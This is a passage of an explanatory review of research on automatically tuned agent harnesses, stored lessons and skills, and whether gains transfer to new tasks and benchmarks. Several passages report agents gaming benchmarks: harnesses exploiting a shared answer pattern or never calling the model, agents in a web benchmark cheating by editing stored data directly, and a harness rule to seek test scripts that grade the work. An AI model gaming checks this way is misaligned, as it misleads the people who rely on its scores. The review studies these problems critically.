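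The held-out questions come from the same source and contain the same pattern. With the harness that Meta-Harness had tuned for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the agent correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the special choice, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Someone who saw only its overall score, 75 out of 124 (60%), might have thought the tiny model had some skill at advanced mathematics.

As in ALFWorld, the held-out tasks were new, but the shortcut worked on them too. Splitting tasks at random prevents a harness from succeeding by memorizing individual answers, but it doesn't remove a flaw found throughout the benchmark. An evaluator who suspects such a flaw can report results separately for tasks with and without the pattern, or add the special choice to questions where it is wrong.

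CREATE's score similarly doesn't account for how much computing a harness uses. It rewards many varied answers, so Meta-Harness produced a harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 that calls the model 20 times per question. More calls also help on new questions, so a held-out test would show a gain. Given the same amount of computing, the original harness achieved 49% of that gain without tuning, and with another model, Qwen3.6-35B, it outscored the tuned harness.

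### What counts as a shortcut?

Ding and colleagues call the overfitting share a lower bound and the remainder an upper bound on general improvement, because an auditor may miss shortcuts or be unable to disable them without breaking something else. The audit found no shortcuts or extra computing in two of the harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, so their entire gains of 8.3 and 12.5 points counted toward the remainder. But both did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks.

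Luck could explain this, because the gains amount to four and six of the 48 development tasks, and the loop had picked each harness for its high score. The significance test compares the winner with the original harness but does not correct for that selection.

The bounds also assume that everything the auditor disabled was a shortcut, which is a matter of judgement. Two edits from another SWE-bench harness are easy to judge. One tells the agent when a command has failed to change any file, which would help with almost any programming task. The other warns the agent that its fix is probably too large if it adds at least 12 lines or deletes at least 8. These limits come from the development tasks, which mostly needed small fixes, and could discourage a correct solution on other tasks.

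The ALFWorld rules are harder to classify. People heat food in microwaves and keep it in fridges, so a written hint to look there seems like common sense. A table of the exact names that the simulator uses is much more specific. Reasonable auditors could disagree about which rules to disable. If they disable a rule that would have helped on other tasks, they overstate the overfitting and understate the remaining gain.

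The estimates also depend on how the computing is matched. On CREATE, AHE increased the average number of model calls per question from 1.04 to 2.46. Because each question needs a whole number of calls, the comparison gave the original harness three, and by this method 75% of the gain came from extra computing. With two calls, the share might have been lower. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than conclusions that don't depend on such choices, like the finding that the ALFWorld controller never calls the model.

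### Tuning a second time

A company will usually tune its agent again when new kinds of task arrive. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tests whether the gains from the first round of tuning survive the second. It compares three tuning methods: RELAI-VCL, Meta-Harness, and GEPA, which rewrites only the agent's instructions. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi all work for RELAI.ai, which sells RELAI-VCL.

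Each method started from the same agent, based on GPT-5.5, and had 200 runs to tune it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers tested each tuned agent on those 12 tasks, then on the same tasks plus 10 new ones. Finally, each method had another 200 runs to tune its agent on all 22 tasks.

The researchers call the middle score "transfer", but more than half of it comes from tasks the methods had already tuned on. Each agent attempted every task twice, which makes 24 runs on the old tasks and 44 on the combined set. Subtracting one from the other gives the result on the new tasks alone:

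| Agent | Old tasks | All 22 tasks ("transfer") | New tasks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The subtraction assumes that the combined score reuses the earlier runs on the old tasks. The paper reports 65.0% for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, which is consistent with this assumption.

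On the new tasks alone, Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL, although the paper reports in a table caption that only RELAI-VCL transferred positively to unseen tasks. RELAI-VCL had the highest combined score because of its results on the tasks used for tuning. The two methods differ by one run, so neither has a real lead. Even if all 20 runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two agents would be about 15 points, so GEPA's loss and the other two methods' gains are also in doubt.

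The contents of the harnesses are more informative. GEPA's instructions grew from 5 to 103 lines and named three of the development tasks, giving lessons for each with exact file paths and error messages, so overfitting is a plausible explanation for its poor result on new tasks. Meta-Harness mainly improved how the agent detects that a command has finished, which is useful for any command-line task.

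RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The researchers suggest that this rule also filters out narrow shortcuts, since an edit that helps one task without harming others is more likely to be general. Its harness names no tasks, but it includes an instruction to look for test files and scripts that might check the agent's work. Programmers do this too, and it may help throughout Terminal-Bench. It wouldn't help the shop, because a refund request comes with no test files.

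After the second round, RELAI-VCL reached 77.3% on the 22 tasks and GEPA 72.7%, while Meta-Harness fell to 59.1%. By then, every task was a development task, so these scores don't measure success on new ones. Meta-Harness's fall is also odd, because the paper reports that all its new candidates scored worse than the existing agent. A loop that keeps the best scorer should therefore have kept that agent and its 68.2%.

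### DarwinX: three more tasks out of 41

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *DarwinX*. Their program, DarwinX, tuned the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet. It keeps a collection of harnesses rather than only the best scorer. A new version can become the basis for further edits if it improves on its parent overall and loses little on tasks the parent could solve. Promising versions must then pass a second test. The program also tries to merge harnesses that solve different tasks.

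The researchers tuned Monet on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, then froze the harness and tested it on 41 held-out tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the original harness solved 25 and the tuned one solved 28, an increase of 7.3 percentage points. On the subset of training tasks used during tuning, the score had risen from 50.5% to 100%.

A gain of three tasks is too small to distinguish from chance here. Zhang, Dai and colleagues report a p-value of 0.45 from McNemar's test, which fits a case where the tuned harness solved five tasks that the original had failed and failed two that the original had solved. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of two tasks to a gain of eight. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size would have required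 about 250 held-out tasks, assuming the same proportions of wins and losses. *HarnessCompass* (2026), another study of automatic tuning, would have had enough, since it uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for tuning and the other 450 for the test.

The result with a second model, GPT-5.5, adds little evidence. The tuned harness also solved three more tasks than the original, 23 versus 20. But technical faults interrupted three of the original's runs, which counted as failures, and only one of the tuned harness's. If the original's three interrupted runs had succeeded, the scores would have been equal.

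The harness may still have improved. The best single estimate is a gain of 7 points, which would be worth having, but the test was too small to confirm it.

A much larger test in the same paper shows that tuning can help on new tasks. WebArena-Infinity has 1,260 tasks in ten web applications, such as copies of Gmail and PayPal. DarwinX tuned Monet on 300 artificial requests, which another program wrote from descriptions of the applications without seeing the benchmark's tasks. A language model graded the tuning runs, and fixed programs graded the final test. Monet solved 43.5% of the benchmark's tasks before tuning and 93.0% afterwards, an increase of 623 tasks.

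These figures count a run as a failure if the agent cheated, for instance by changing the application's stored data directly instead of using the application. The audit found 293 invalid runs with the original harness and 17 with the tuned one, so cheating doesn't explain the improvement.

The original harness, Monet, was a weak starting point, though, because it was a coding agent to which the researchers had just given a browser. Browser Use, an existing harness for web tasks, solved 86.1% with the same model. Part of DarwinX's gain therefore made up for the poor start, and its lead over Browser Use was about seven points. The new tasks also took place in the same ten applications, so the test covers unfamiliar requests but not unfamiliar websites.

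### Stricter rules for keeping edits

The simplest protection against overfitting is to choose the final harness by its score on a separate validation set. Ding and colleagues tried this with Meta-Harness in 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The proposer could see the overall validation score but not the individual tasks. Choosing by validation score instead of development score improved the held-out result in 10 cases and worsened it in 6. The average improvement was about 8 points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1 point on LiveMath, where the validation questions shared the flaw. The held-out gain was still smaller than the original development gain in 14 of the 16 cases.

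*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts the loop itself. The loop makes fewer edits per round over time, to make it easier to tell which one helped. Before any scoring, a language model rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The loop also measures how much the original harness's score varies from run to run, and rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that variation. Larger increases in computing require larger gains.

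They tested the restrictions on a legal benchmark with 120 development tasks and 40 held-out ones. An unrestricted loop raised the development score by 3.4 points and the held-out score by 2.0. The restricted loop gained only 1.1 points on the development tasks but 2.3 on the held-out ones. Four earlier tuning methods, tested in the same way, gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on the held-out tasks. With only 40 held-out tasks, the results are too close to rank the methods, but every method improved the held-out score. Li and colleagues tuned a harness for four rounds on just three tasks about optimizing computer systems, and it also did better on held-out tasks of that kind, though by less.

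Memorization is harder when the development tasks have little in common. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every round, so an edit has to work across several kinds of task at once. A narrow rule, such as one about water bottles, would gain very little.

In Xia and colleagues' legal test, the clearest benefit of restricting the tuning was lower token use. The agent used 2.42 million tokens per run after restricted tuning, compared with 3.80 million after unrestricted tuning. The original harness used only 1.56 million, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the gain from tuning comes from extra computing. Before paying for 55% more tokens on every run, a buyer should test the original harness with the same token budget.

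## Lessons stored from past runs and their use on new tasks

A builder can have the agent write down what worked or failed in a run and consult those notes on later tasks, instead of tuning the whole harness.

Suppose the refund agent saves the trajectory of the bottle return. Replaying it unchanged would register the wrong return for the wrong customer, so a language model has to turn the record into a general procedure. It replaces the customer's name, the order number and the $54.04 with blanks, and keeps the step of asking for confirmation. The limit of one return or exchange per order belongs in notes for this shop's other returns, but not in notes for another shop. Which details to drop therefore depends on the task distribution, and one run doesn't show which of its details would be the same elsewhere.

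Developers store such notes in several forms. A stored workflow is a list of steps. A memory entry is a short lesson that the harness retrieves when a new task looks similar. A skill is a document or folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for one kind of task.

### Agent Workflow Memory

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind for web agents. A language model reads trajectories and extracts routines, called workflows, that are shorter than a whole task, such as searching for a product on Amazon. It replaces task-specific details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". Each workflow includes a description of its goal and a series of steps, each with the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The harness adds the workflows to the model's instructions.

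The workflows can come from training examples or from the agent's own runs during a test. For the agent's own runs, a language model labels each one a success or a failure, and the system learns only from those labeled successes. If the model labels a failed run a success, the agent stores a wrong workflow.

On WebArena, an agent based on GPT-4 solved 35.5% of tasks with workflows learned during the test, while a similar agent without them solved 15.0%. But WebArena generates many tasks from shared templates, so a workflow from one task may nearly solve another from the same template. With only one task per template, the agents solved 33.2% and 20.5%, respectively. The gain fell from 20.5 percentage points to 12.7, which suggests that part of it came from repeated templates.

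Mind2Web, a second benchmark, tests whether an agent chooses the right next action on a web page. Its held-out tasks come from known websites, new websites or new domains. The table gives the share of correct steps, with an earlier agent, MindAct, as the baseline.

| Held-out tasks | MindAct | Workflows from training examples | Workflows learned during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, known websites | 36.2% | 45.1% | 43.6% |
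| New websites | 30.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| New domains | 18.6% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

The middle column is evidence of transfer between domains, but the last column isn't, because its workflows came from other test tasks. For new domains, though, the researchers picked the stored workflows at random, so the 14-point gain may come more from other differences between the two agents than from the lessons. Completing whole tasks was much harder than choosing single steps. In new domains, the agent with workflows from training examples completed 0.7% of tasks, and MindAct completed 1.0%.

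Removing the details made little difference. A simpler version that kept them did equally well on WebArena (35.6%) and got 43.4% of steps right on Mind2Web's known websites, compared with 45.1% for the version that removed them.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory learned only from successes. Later systems, such as ReasoningBank, also store lessons from failures. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that a relevant memory of a past success can still be wrong for the current task. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) asks evaluators to report separately on repeats of an old task, new variants of it, and different tasks with a shared structure, because they may otherwise mistake copying for learning.

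### Repairing failures without improving on new tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested what agents can learn from failure alone. They compared three ways of storing experience. ReasoningBank keeps memory entries, SkillOpt edits a skill document, and Evo-Harness compiles general strategies and procedures for recurring kinds of task. They tested ten models in four environments: simulated household chores (ALFWorld), customer service ($\tau^2$-Bench, a successor to $\tau$-bench), web navigation (WebArena) and online shopping (WebShop).

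Each agent started without any lessons and worked through tasks that the same model had failed three times in a row. It updated its notes only after failed runs. The researchers hid from the agent the grader's verdicts, the correct answers and the fact that every run it learned from had failed. At several checkpoints, they froze the notes and tested the agent on held-out tasks.

They report two measures. Let $g(t, M)$ be 1 if a run of task $t$ with notes $M$ succeeds, and 0 if it fails. Then

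$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g(t_j, M_j), \qquad \text{held-out success} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} g(t, M_c).$$

For recovery, the agent retries each of the $J$ failed tasks $t_j$ once, using its notes $M_j$ as they stood right after the update from that task. For held-out success, it attempts every task in a fixed set $H$ with its notes $M_c$ from checkpoint $c$. WebShop gives partial credit, so its results are average scores instead.

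Only a higher success rate on held-out tasks is evidence of transfer. An agent could succeed at a household task it had failed before by using the note "the statue is on shelf 1", which is useless in another house. It could also succeed by luck. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, and it still has a 10% chance of succeeding on the next attempt even if it has learned nothing.

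An experiment in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* shows how much retries alone can achieve. With up to four attempts per task and unchanged notes, an agent solved 51 of 87 command-line tasks. When the system could revise the notes after each failure, the agent solved 53. Without the run with unchanged notes for comparison, most successes on later attempts would have looked like learning.

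Zhao and colleagues found that agents solved some tasks they had previously failed but rarely improved on new ones. They call this the repair–generalization gap. On WebArena's Reddit tasks, for example, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded on 11.1% of retries, but its held-out successes fell from 15 to 13 out of 27. In the shopping environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's average held-out score with Evo-Harness fell from 31.1% to 23.8%. Some agents did improve, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6% to 32.2% on the same benchmark. Extending the household experiment to 800 failed tasks didn't close the gap.

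Each held-out task ran only once per checkpoint, so a loss of two tasks in 27 could easily be due to chance. Large, lasting gains were rare across many combinations of model, method and environment, which is stronger evidence.

### Four ways to learn the wrong lesson

To find out why, annotators compared stored lessons with the failed runs they came from. They looked for four types of error, and one update could contain several. The rates are the lowest and highest across eleven combinations of model, method and environment.

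| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| False success: the lesson praises behaviour that contributed to the failure | An agent that ran out of steps stores its exhaustive search as a good strategy | 20–44% |
| Misattribution: the lesson misses the real cause or invents one | An agent on the wrong category page treats the page's filters as proof that it is in the right place | 25–53% |
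| Distortion: the lesson loses a condition or becomes too certain | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 20–35% |
| Harmful guidance: a mistaken judgement becomes an instruction | "After three failed explanations, transfer the customer to a person" | 23–43% |

In the first example, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept searching until it ran out of steps. The lesson it drew was to finish searching one type of container before starting the next.

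The transfer rule came from a phone-support task in which the customer couldn't find a setting. In two later runs, the agent cited the rule and transferred the customer although it hadn't tried every repair. In one of them, the agent had caused the confusion by telling the customer to look on the phone for "run_speed_test", the name of an internal function. Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't repeat these runs without the rule, so they can't show that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

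The experiment's design made some of these errors more likely, because an agent that doesn't know it failed has more reason to praise what it did. But wrong lessons can't be the whole explanation. In five configurations, the researchers kept only lessons that people had verified as correct. Recovery improved modestly in all five, but in four of them the agent's final held-out score was no higher than the same agent's score without lessons. Many of the correct lessons were tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

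### Lessons from successes

The researchers then relaxed the rules for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Showing it the grader's verdicts and letting it return to the environment to investigate a failure each helped somewhat, but learning from successful runs generally produced larger gains on held-out tasks than either change. A mixture of successes and failures also helped, but usually less than successes alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a success shows a whole sequence of actions that works, while a failure shows what went wrong.

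This is plausible, but the comparison changed the tasks as well as the outcomes. Successful runs came from tasks the model had solved three times, and failed runs from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from easier tasks may help with the many held-out tasks that a model can almost solve. To separate the effect of a run's outcome from that of task difficulty, an evaluator could take tasks the agent solves about half the time and store lessons from either its successes or its failures on those same tasks.

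Lessons from successes can also be narrow. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled skills from verified successful runs by a "teacher" agent. On one benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, the skills added 11 to 18 points on tasks the teacher had solved, but only 2 to 6 on tasks it had failed, which supplied no runs for the skills. The failed tasks were also harder, so narrow lessons may not explain the whole difference.

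### Skills that help on new tasks

Other studies from 2026 are more encouraging. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The skills were written independently of the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that included a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, so the skills could not contain answers.

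This shows that a written procedure can help with tasks its author never saw, but not that agents can write such procedures. In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before starting work and then did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Some of that loss came from the effort of writing the skills and from agents that never found them afterwards. The 16.6-point average gain from human-written skills is probably too high for ordinary work, because the researchers excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

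Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, extracted useful skills from an agent's own runs. Their system collects trajectories from 200 spreadsheet tasks, and a separate copy of the model analyzes each one and proposes a change to the skill. The system then merges the proposals, keeping recurring patterns and discarding one-off tricks. One frequent lesson was to recalculate formulas after writing them and read back the results.

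Lessons from failed runs can transfer to new tasks. On 200 held-out spreadsheet tasks, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models solved 48.3% with a skill written by people at Anthropic. Adding lessons from failed runs alone raised this to 65.8%, and adding lessons from both failed and successful runs raised it to 69.8%.

The results were less consistent on questions about tables. Lessons from successes lowered the larger model's score on one such benchmark by 10.4 points. The paper's most prominent gain, 57.7 points on the same benchmark, started from a weak skill that the model had written without any runs. The final score was only about 7 points above the human-written skill's score.

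The memory system in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* is a second counterexample, from customer service. It learned from failures on 16 retail tasks and was then frozen for a test on 86 others. The final versions from three rounds of development raised the success rate from 54.1% by 9 to 12 percentage points. An intermediate version gained 17 points, but the researchers could identify it as the best only from its score on the held-out tasks. The system brought no clear gain on airline tasks, because there were few failures left that it could repair.

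### Why the results differ

These studies differ in what the writer of a lesson can check. In Ni and colleagues' system, the analyst of a failed run can compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix before proposing it. It discards failures it can't explain. When the researchers replaced it with a single model call given only the log, the resulting skills were worse in most settings. But verification is only part of the explanation, since the lessons people checked for Zhao and colleagues still didn't transfer.

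Merging lessons from many runs at once may help separate general rules from accidents, but it accounts for only a small part of the spreadsheet gains. When Ni and colleagues instead edited the skill after every failed run, the larger model still reached 61.8%, compared with 65.8% when they merged lessons.

The choice of tasks may matter more. Zhao and colleagues used only tasks that a model had failed three times. The model may have failed some of these because it lacked abilities that notes can't supply. An ordinary set of development tasks also includes failures caused by a forgotten check or an unusual file format, which a short rule can prevent. Many such rules apply across spreadsheet tasks, but command-line tasks have less in common. In thirteen attempts, the retail memory system found no lesson from command-line tasks that passed its own checks.

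A lesson also has to reach the agent when the agent needs it. In the retail experiments, an agent with ten skills permanently in its instructions succeeded 65.6% of the time. With the same ten skills, it succeeded 83.6% of the time when the harness tracked unfinished goals and supplied the relevant skill just before the agent changed a record. Most of the gain came from the tracking, since an agent with tracking but no skills reached 82.0%. The system's lessons from failures were largely about keeping track of a customer's requests, which applies to almost any order.

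In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested six methods, including SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, with the same model, agent and tasks, which removed some of the differences between studies. The methods produced 36 skills across six benchmarks, and 21 of them improved results on the training tasks. On held-out tasks of the same kind, most of those 21 kept only part of the gain (13 skills), while 5 kept all of it and 3 kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on held-out tasks than it did with no skill. These counts are rough because each benchmark had only 17 to 40 held-out tasks.

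The skills that transferred badly often turned a detail of one task into a rule for all. In one SkillOpt run, for example, an edit instructed the agent to create a summary file for every task, rather than only for tasks that required one. This raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the held-out score by 5. Another edit from the same run added general checks, such as counting rows and columns, and raised the training score by 2.5 points and the held-out score by 10. A language model that read only the edits predicted that both would do harm, so a builder has to test each edit by running it.

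An agent can overgeneralize a sensible habit in the same way. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), one agent learned to choose the simplest of several nearly equal solutions. On a new research task, this led it to leave out variables that the analysis needed.

Piao and colleagues propose storing only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, the model uses the guide to write a fresh skill from that task's files and tools, then throws the skill away. This method had the highest held-out score on all six benchmarks. Unlike the other methods, however, it also checked its output and could retry once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing fresh skills.

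Nearly all these tests give an agent the right skill or a small set of relevant ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that in practice an agent has to choose from whatever skill library its owner has installed, and often has memories of earlier work as well. If the shop stores a lesson from every refund, it should therefore test the same agent on new requests with and without the whole library.

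## Transfer to other benchmarks, domains and models

A held-out test usually takes its new tasks from the same source as the development tasks, so the two sets share other features besides the kind of work. For example, the shop's held-out requests use the same return function, simulated customer and grader as the requests its builder practised on. A shortcut that exploits a shared feature works on both sets, as the shortcuts in ALFWorld and LiveMath did.

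An external benchmark has fewer of these shared features, because other people wrote its tasks, tools and grader. Xia and colleagues restricted the tuning loop to reduce overfitting, and they define generalization as transfer to unseen benchmarks with different task descriptions, tool interfaces or graders. Passing such a test is stronger evidence for a broad claim, but it doesn't replace the narrower test, because a refund workflow that fails at airline bookings may still be excellent at refunds.

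### Training on office work, testing on software

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer by changing a model's weights instead of its harness. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office-style tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsing, but no software engineering. The model first imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6, then practised the same tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards better runs. The researchers tested it on 40 held-out tasks of their own and on five external benchmarks, with one attempt per task.

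| Test | Kind of work | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own held-out tasks | Office work | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
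| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

All five external scores rose, but the gain on the researchers' own tasks was almost twice the largest external gain. Toolathlon, which had the second-largest gain, is the benchmark closest to the training tasks. The researchers modelled their collection on it and reused some of its tool code.

An external benchmark stops being a fair test if its scores guide training. The researchers considered Toolathlon results when they chose the base model family and the model to imitate. After that, they used no external scores to design the reward, adjust training settings, choose between model versions or decide when to stop training. They also kept all external tasks and graders out of training.

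They then compared trajectories from the old and new models. In one library task, the old model produced a partial list of 44 books, read the file back and declared the catalogue complete. The new model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. The researchers looked mainly at tasks that only the new model had solved, so these examples don't show how common such checks are. Counts from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are better evidence. The share of runs that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines the model added fell from 416 to 112.

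The reward didn't cover software tests, so the model may have learned to check its work on office tasks and kept doing so when programming. It may also have picked up the habit from Kimi, whose trajectories it imitated. The researchers didn't evaluate the two stages of training separately, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The reward also gave low-scoring runs some credit for calling tools and finishing normally, so part of the gain could come from the model giving up less often.

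The researchers trained the model only once and give no confidence intervals. If we treat the two SWE-Bench Pro scores as separate samples, the 5.8-point gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so luck with the tasks is unlikely to explain it. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks out of 89 and could easily be chance. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which can't be measured from one run. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks to AI developers and so benefits if such tasks prove widely useful.

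### Moving a workflow to another kind of task

*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether workflows tuned on one benchmark help on another. It used four existing programs that tune workflows in advance, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The three transfers tested were between two mathematics benchmarks, between two programming benchmarks, and from programming to question answering.

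Their transfer table shows how far each score falls below that of a workflow tuned on the target benchmark itself. By this measure, distance hardly seems to matter. The program MaAS loses 2.64 points when it moves between programming benchmarks and 2.63 when it moves from programming to question answering. Comparing the same scores with those of GPT-4o-mini without any workflow gives a very different result:

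| Program | Mathematics to mathematics | Programming to programming | Programming to question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | −2.9 | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| AutoFlow | −0.2 | +2.9 | −3.8 |
| AFlow | +2.0 | +7.0 | −0.6 |
| MaAS | +3.4 | +7.6 | −0.9 |

When transferred between the programming benchmarks, MaAS kept about three quarters of the 10.3-point gain it gets from tuning directly on the target. On question answering, all four programs did worse than the model alone. The losses for AFlow and MaAS are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that anything useful carried over. ADAS scores below the model alone on all three targets even when it tunes on the target itself. Transfer lowered its score by a further 1.9 to 3.9 points, which accounts for most of its total loss on mathematics and question answering.

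The researchers' own program, HierFlow, shows no drop, but it searches for a new workflow for every question. There is no finished workflow to move, so its "transfer" scores are its ordinary scores and aren't evidence that a workflow transfers. Searching each time is a reasonable way to avoid the problem, though it takes about four minutes and costs about two cents per question on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

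### The same harness with another model

A team that switches to a newer model will want to keep its tuned harness. In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned a coding harness with GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then froze it and ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's score on all 500 tasks rose from 70.0% to 73.8%.

That figure includes the 50 tasks used for tuning. On the other 450, Claude improved by 3.4 points, from 70.2% to 73.6%, while GPT-5.4 improved by 8.8. Claude had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because the harness also reduced its failures by a smaller proportion (11%, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4). If we treat Claude's two scores as separate samples, its gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. Pairing the results by task would give a more precise estimate.

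In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to tune a harness for GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone. This raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%. When they moved the same harness to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, the gain was 5.6 points.

When the researchers repeated the tuning from the start with Opus, the second harness also gained only 5.6 points. The difference between the two models is therefore no larger than the difference between two attempts at tuning, so it does not show that over a third of the benefit was specific to Opus.

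Each of these studies tried one new model and kept the same benchmark. A harness can also make up for a weakness that a newer model doesn't have, so the shop should test the new model with both the tuned harness and the original one before it switches.

### Five benchmarks that the tuning never used

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Qiankai Xu had GPT-5.6 Sol tune its own 49-line harness on tasks from five benchmarks, then ran the result on five others. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, a gain of 12.5 points with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 16.3.

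Nearly all the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a large collection of documents for an answer. The score there rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, and the interval included zero.

The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a broad search could return tens of millions of characters, far more than the model can read, and this stopped the run with an error on 65 tasks. The tuned harness shortens long outputs, and with it the agent solved 57 of those 65 tasks.

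This is real transfer, since the model had added the fix while working on other benchmarks. But the fix mostly repaired a defect in a very bare harness. Codex, OpenAI's existing harness, averaged 71.2 on the same five benchmarks without this tuning. A company that already uses a mature harness shouldn't expect a 12-point gain.

### How far a skill carries

The external benchmarks differ from the development tasks in many ways at once, so they don't show which differences matter. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the degree of difference more gradually. They trained three small Qwen3 models on 2,954 computer-generated tasks, most of which link several services. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location.

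One test used familiar services in combinations that had never appeared together in training. The gains over the untrained models, in percentage points of task success, were:

| Model size (parameters) | Combinations used in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

More than half of the gain remained in each case. Another test used tasks that needed 16 to 18 or 24 to 28 tool calls, while the training tasks needed at most 14. As training progressed, the two larger models passed more of the checks on both sets, but the smallest got worse on the longer tasks late in training. These scores are the share of checks passed, so a model could score higher without finishing more tasks.

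The researchers also sorted tasks from four external benchmarks by how closely their instructions resembled those in the training data. The two larger models improved on average even on the least similar tasks, and gains didn't consistently increase with similarity. Absolute scores remained low. On one planning benchmark, the largest model improved from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Similar instructions don't guarantee transfer, because an agent also depends on how its software presents information. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to process tables in 16 steps. During training, it saw the contents of only the tables needed for the next step. After each of three training runs, the model completed all 50 new tasks in this compact view. It completed none of the same tasks when the display showed every table.

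The compact view also gives clues about which table to use, so a model moved to the full view loses that help as well as gaining distractions. The researchers therefore tried a view that always shows the two most recent tables, regardless of the correct next step. Models trained this way completed 38 to 44 of the 50 tasks in that view but only 2 with every table visible. In a science simulation, however, training a much larger model on a compact view improved its individual decisions in both views. The failure is therefore not universal, but a shop that redesigns its order screen to show a customer's whole history should retest the agent, even if the refund rules haven't changed.

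Nie and colleagues also found much weaker transfer to longer tasks than Yu and colleagues did. A model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 new four-step tasks, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with 16. The two studies used different tasks, models and scoring. Nie and colleagues counted only complete successes, as a customer would, because a refund may not arrive even if most of its steps were done correctly.

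### What makes transfer likely

A harness change helps on new tasks when they have the problem it solves or, in Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, when the relevant mechanism is the same in both places. Within two rounds of tuning, all four models in Xu's study had limited the length of outputs, set time limits for commands and shortened long conversation histories. Any agent that runs commands may need these features. Three models also added a check that the agent had delivered its result before it stopped. This check would suit the refund agent too, because the customer gets no money if the agent only describes the refund.

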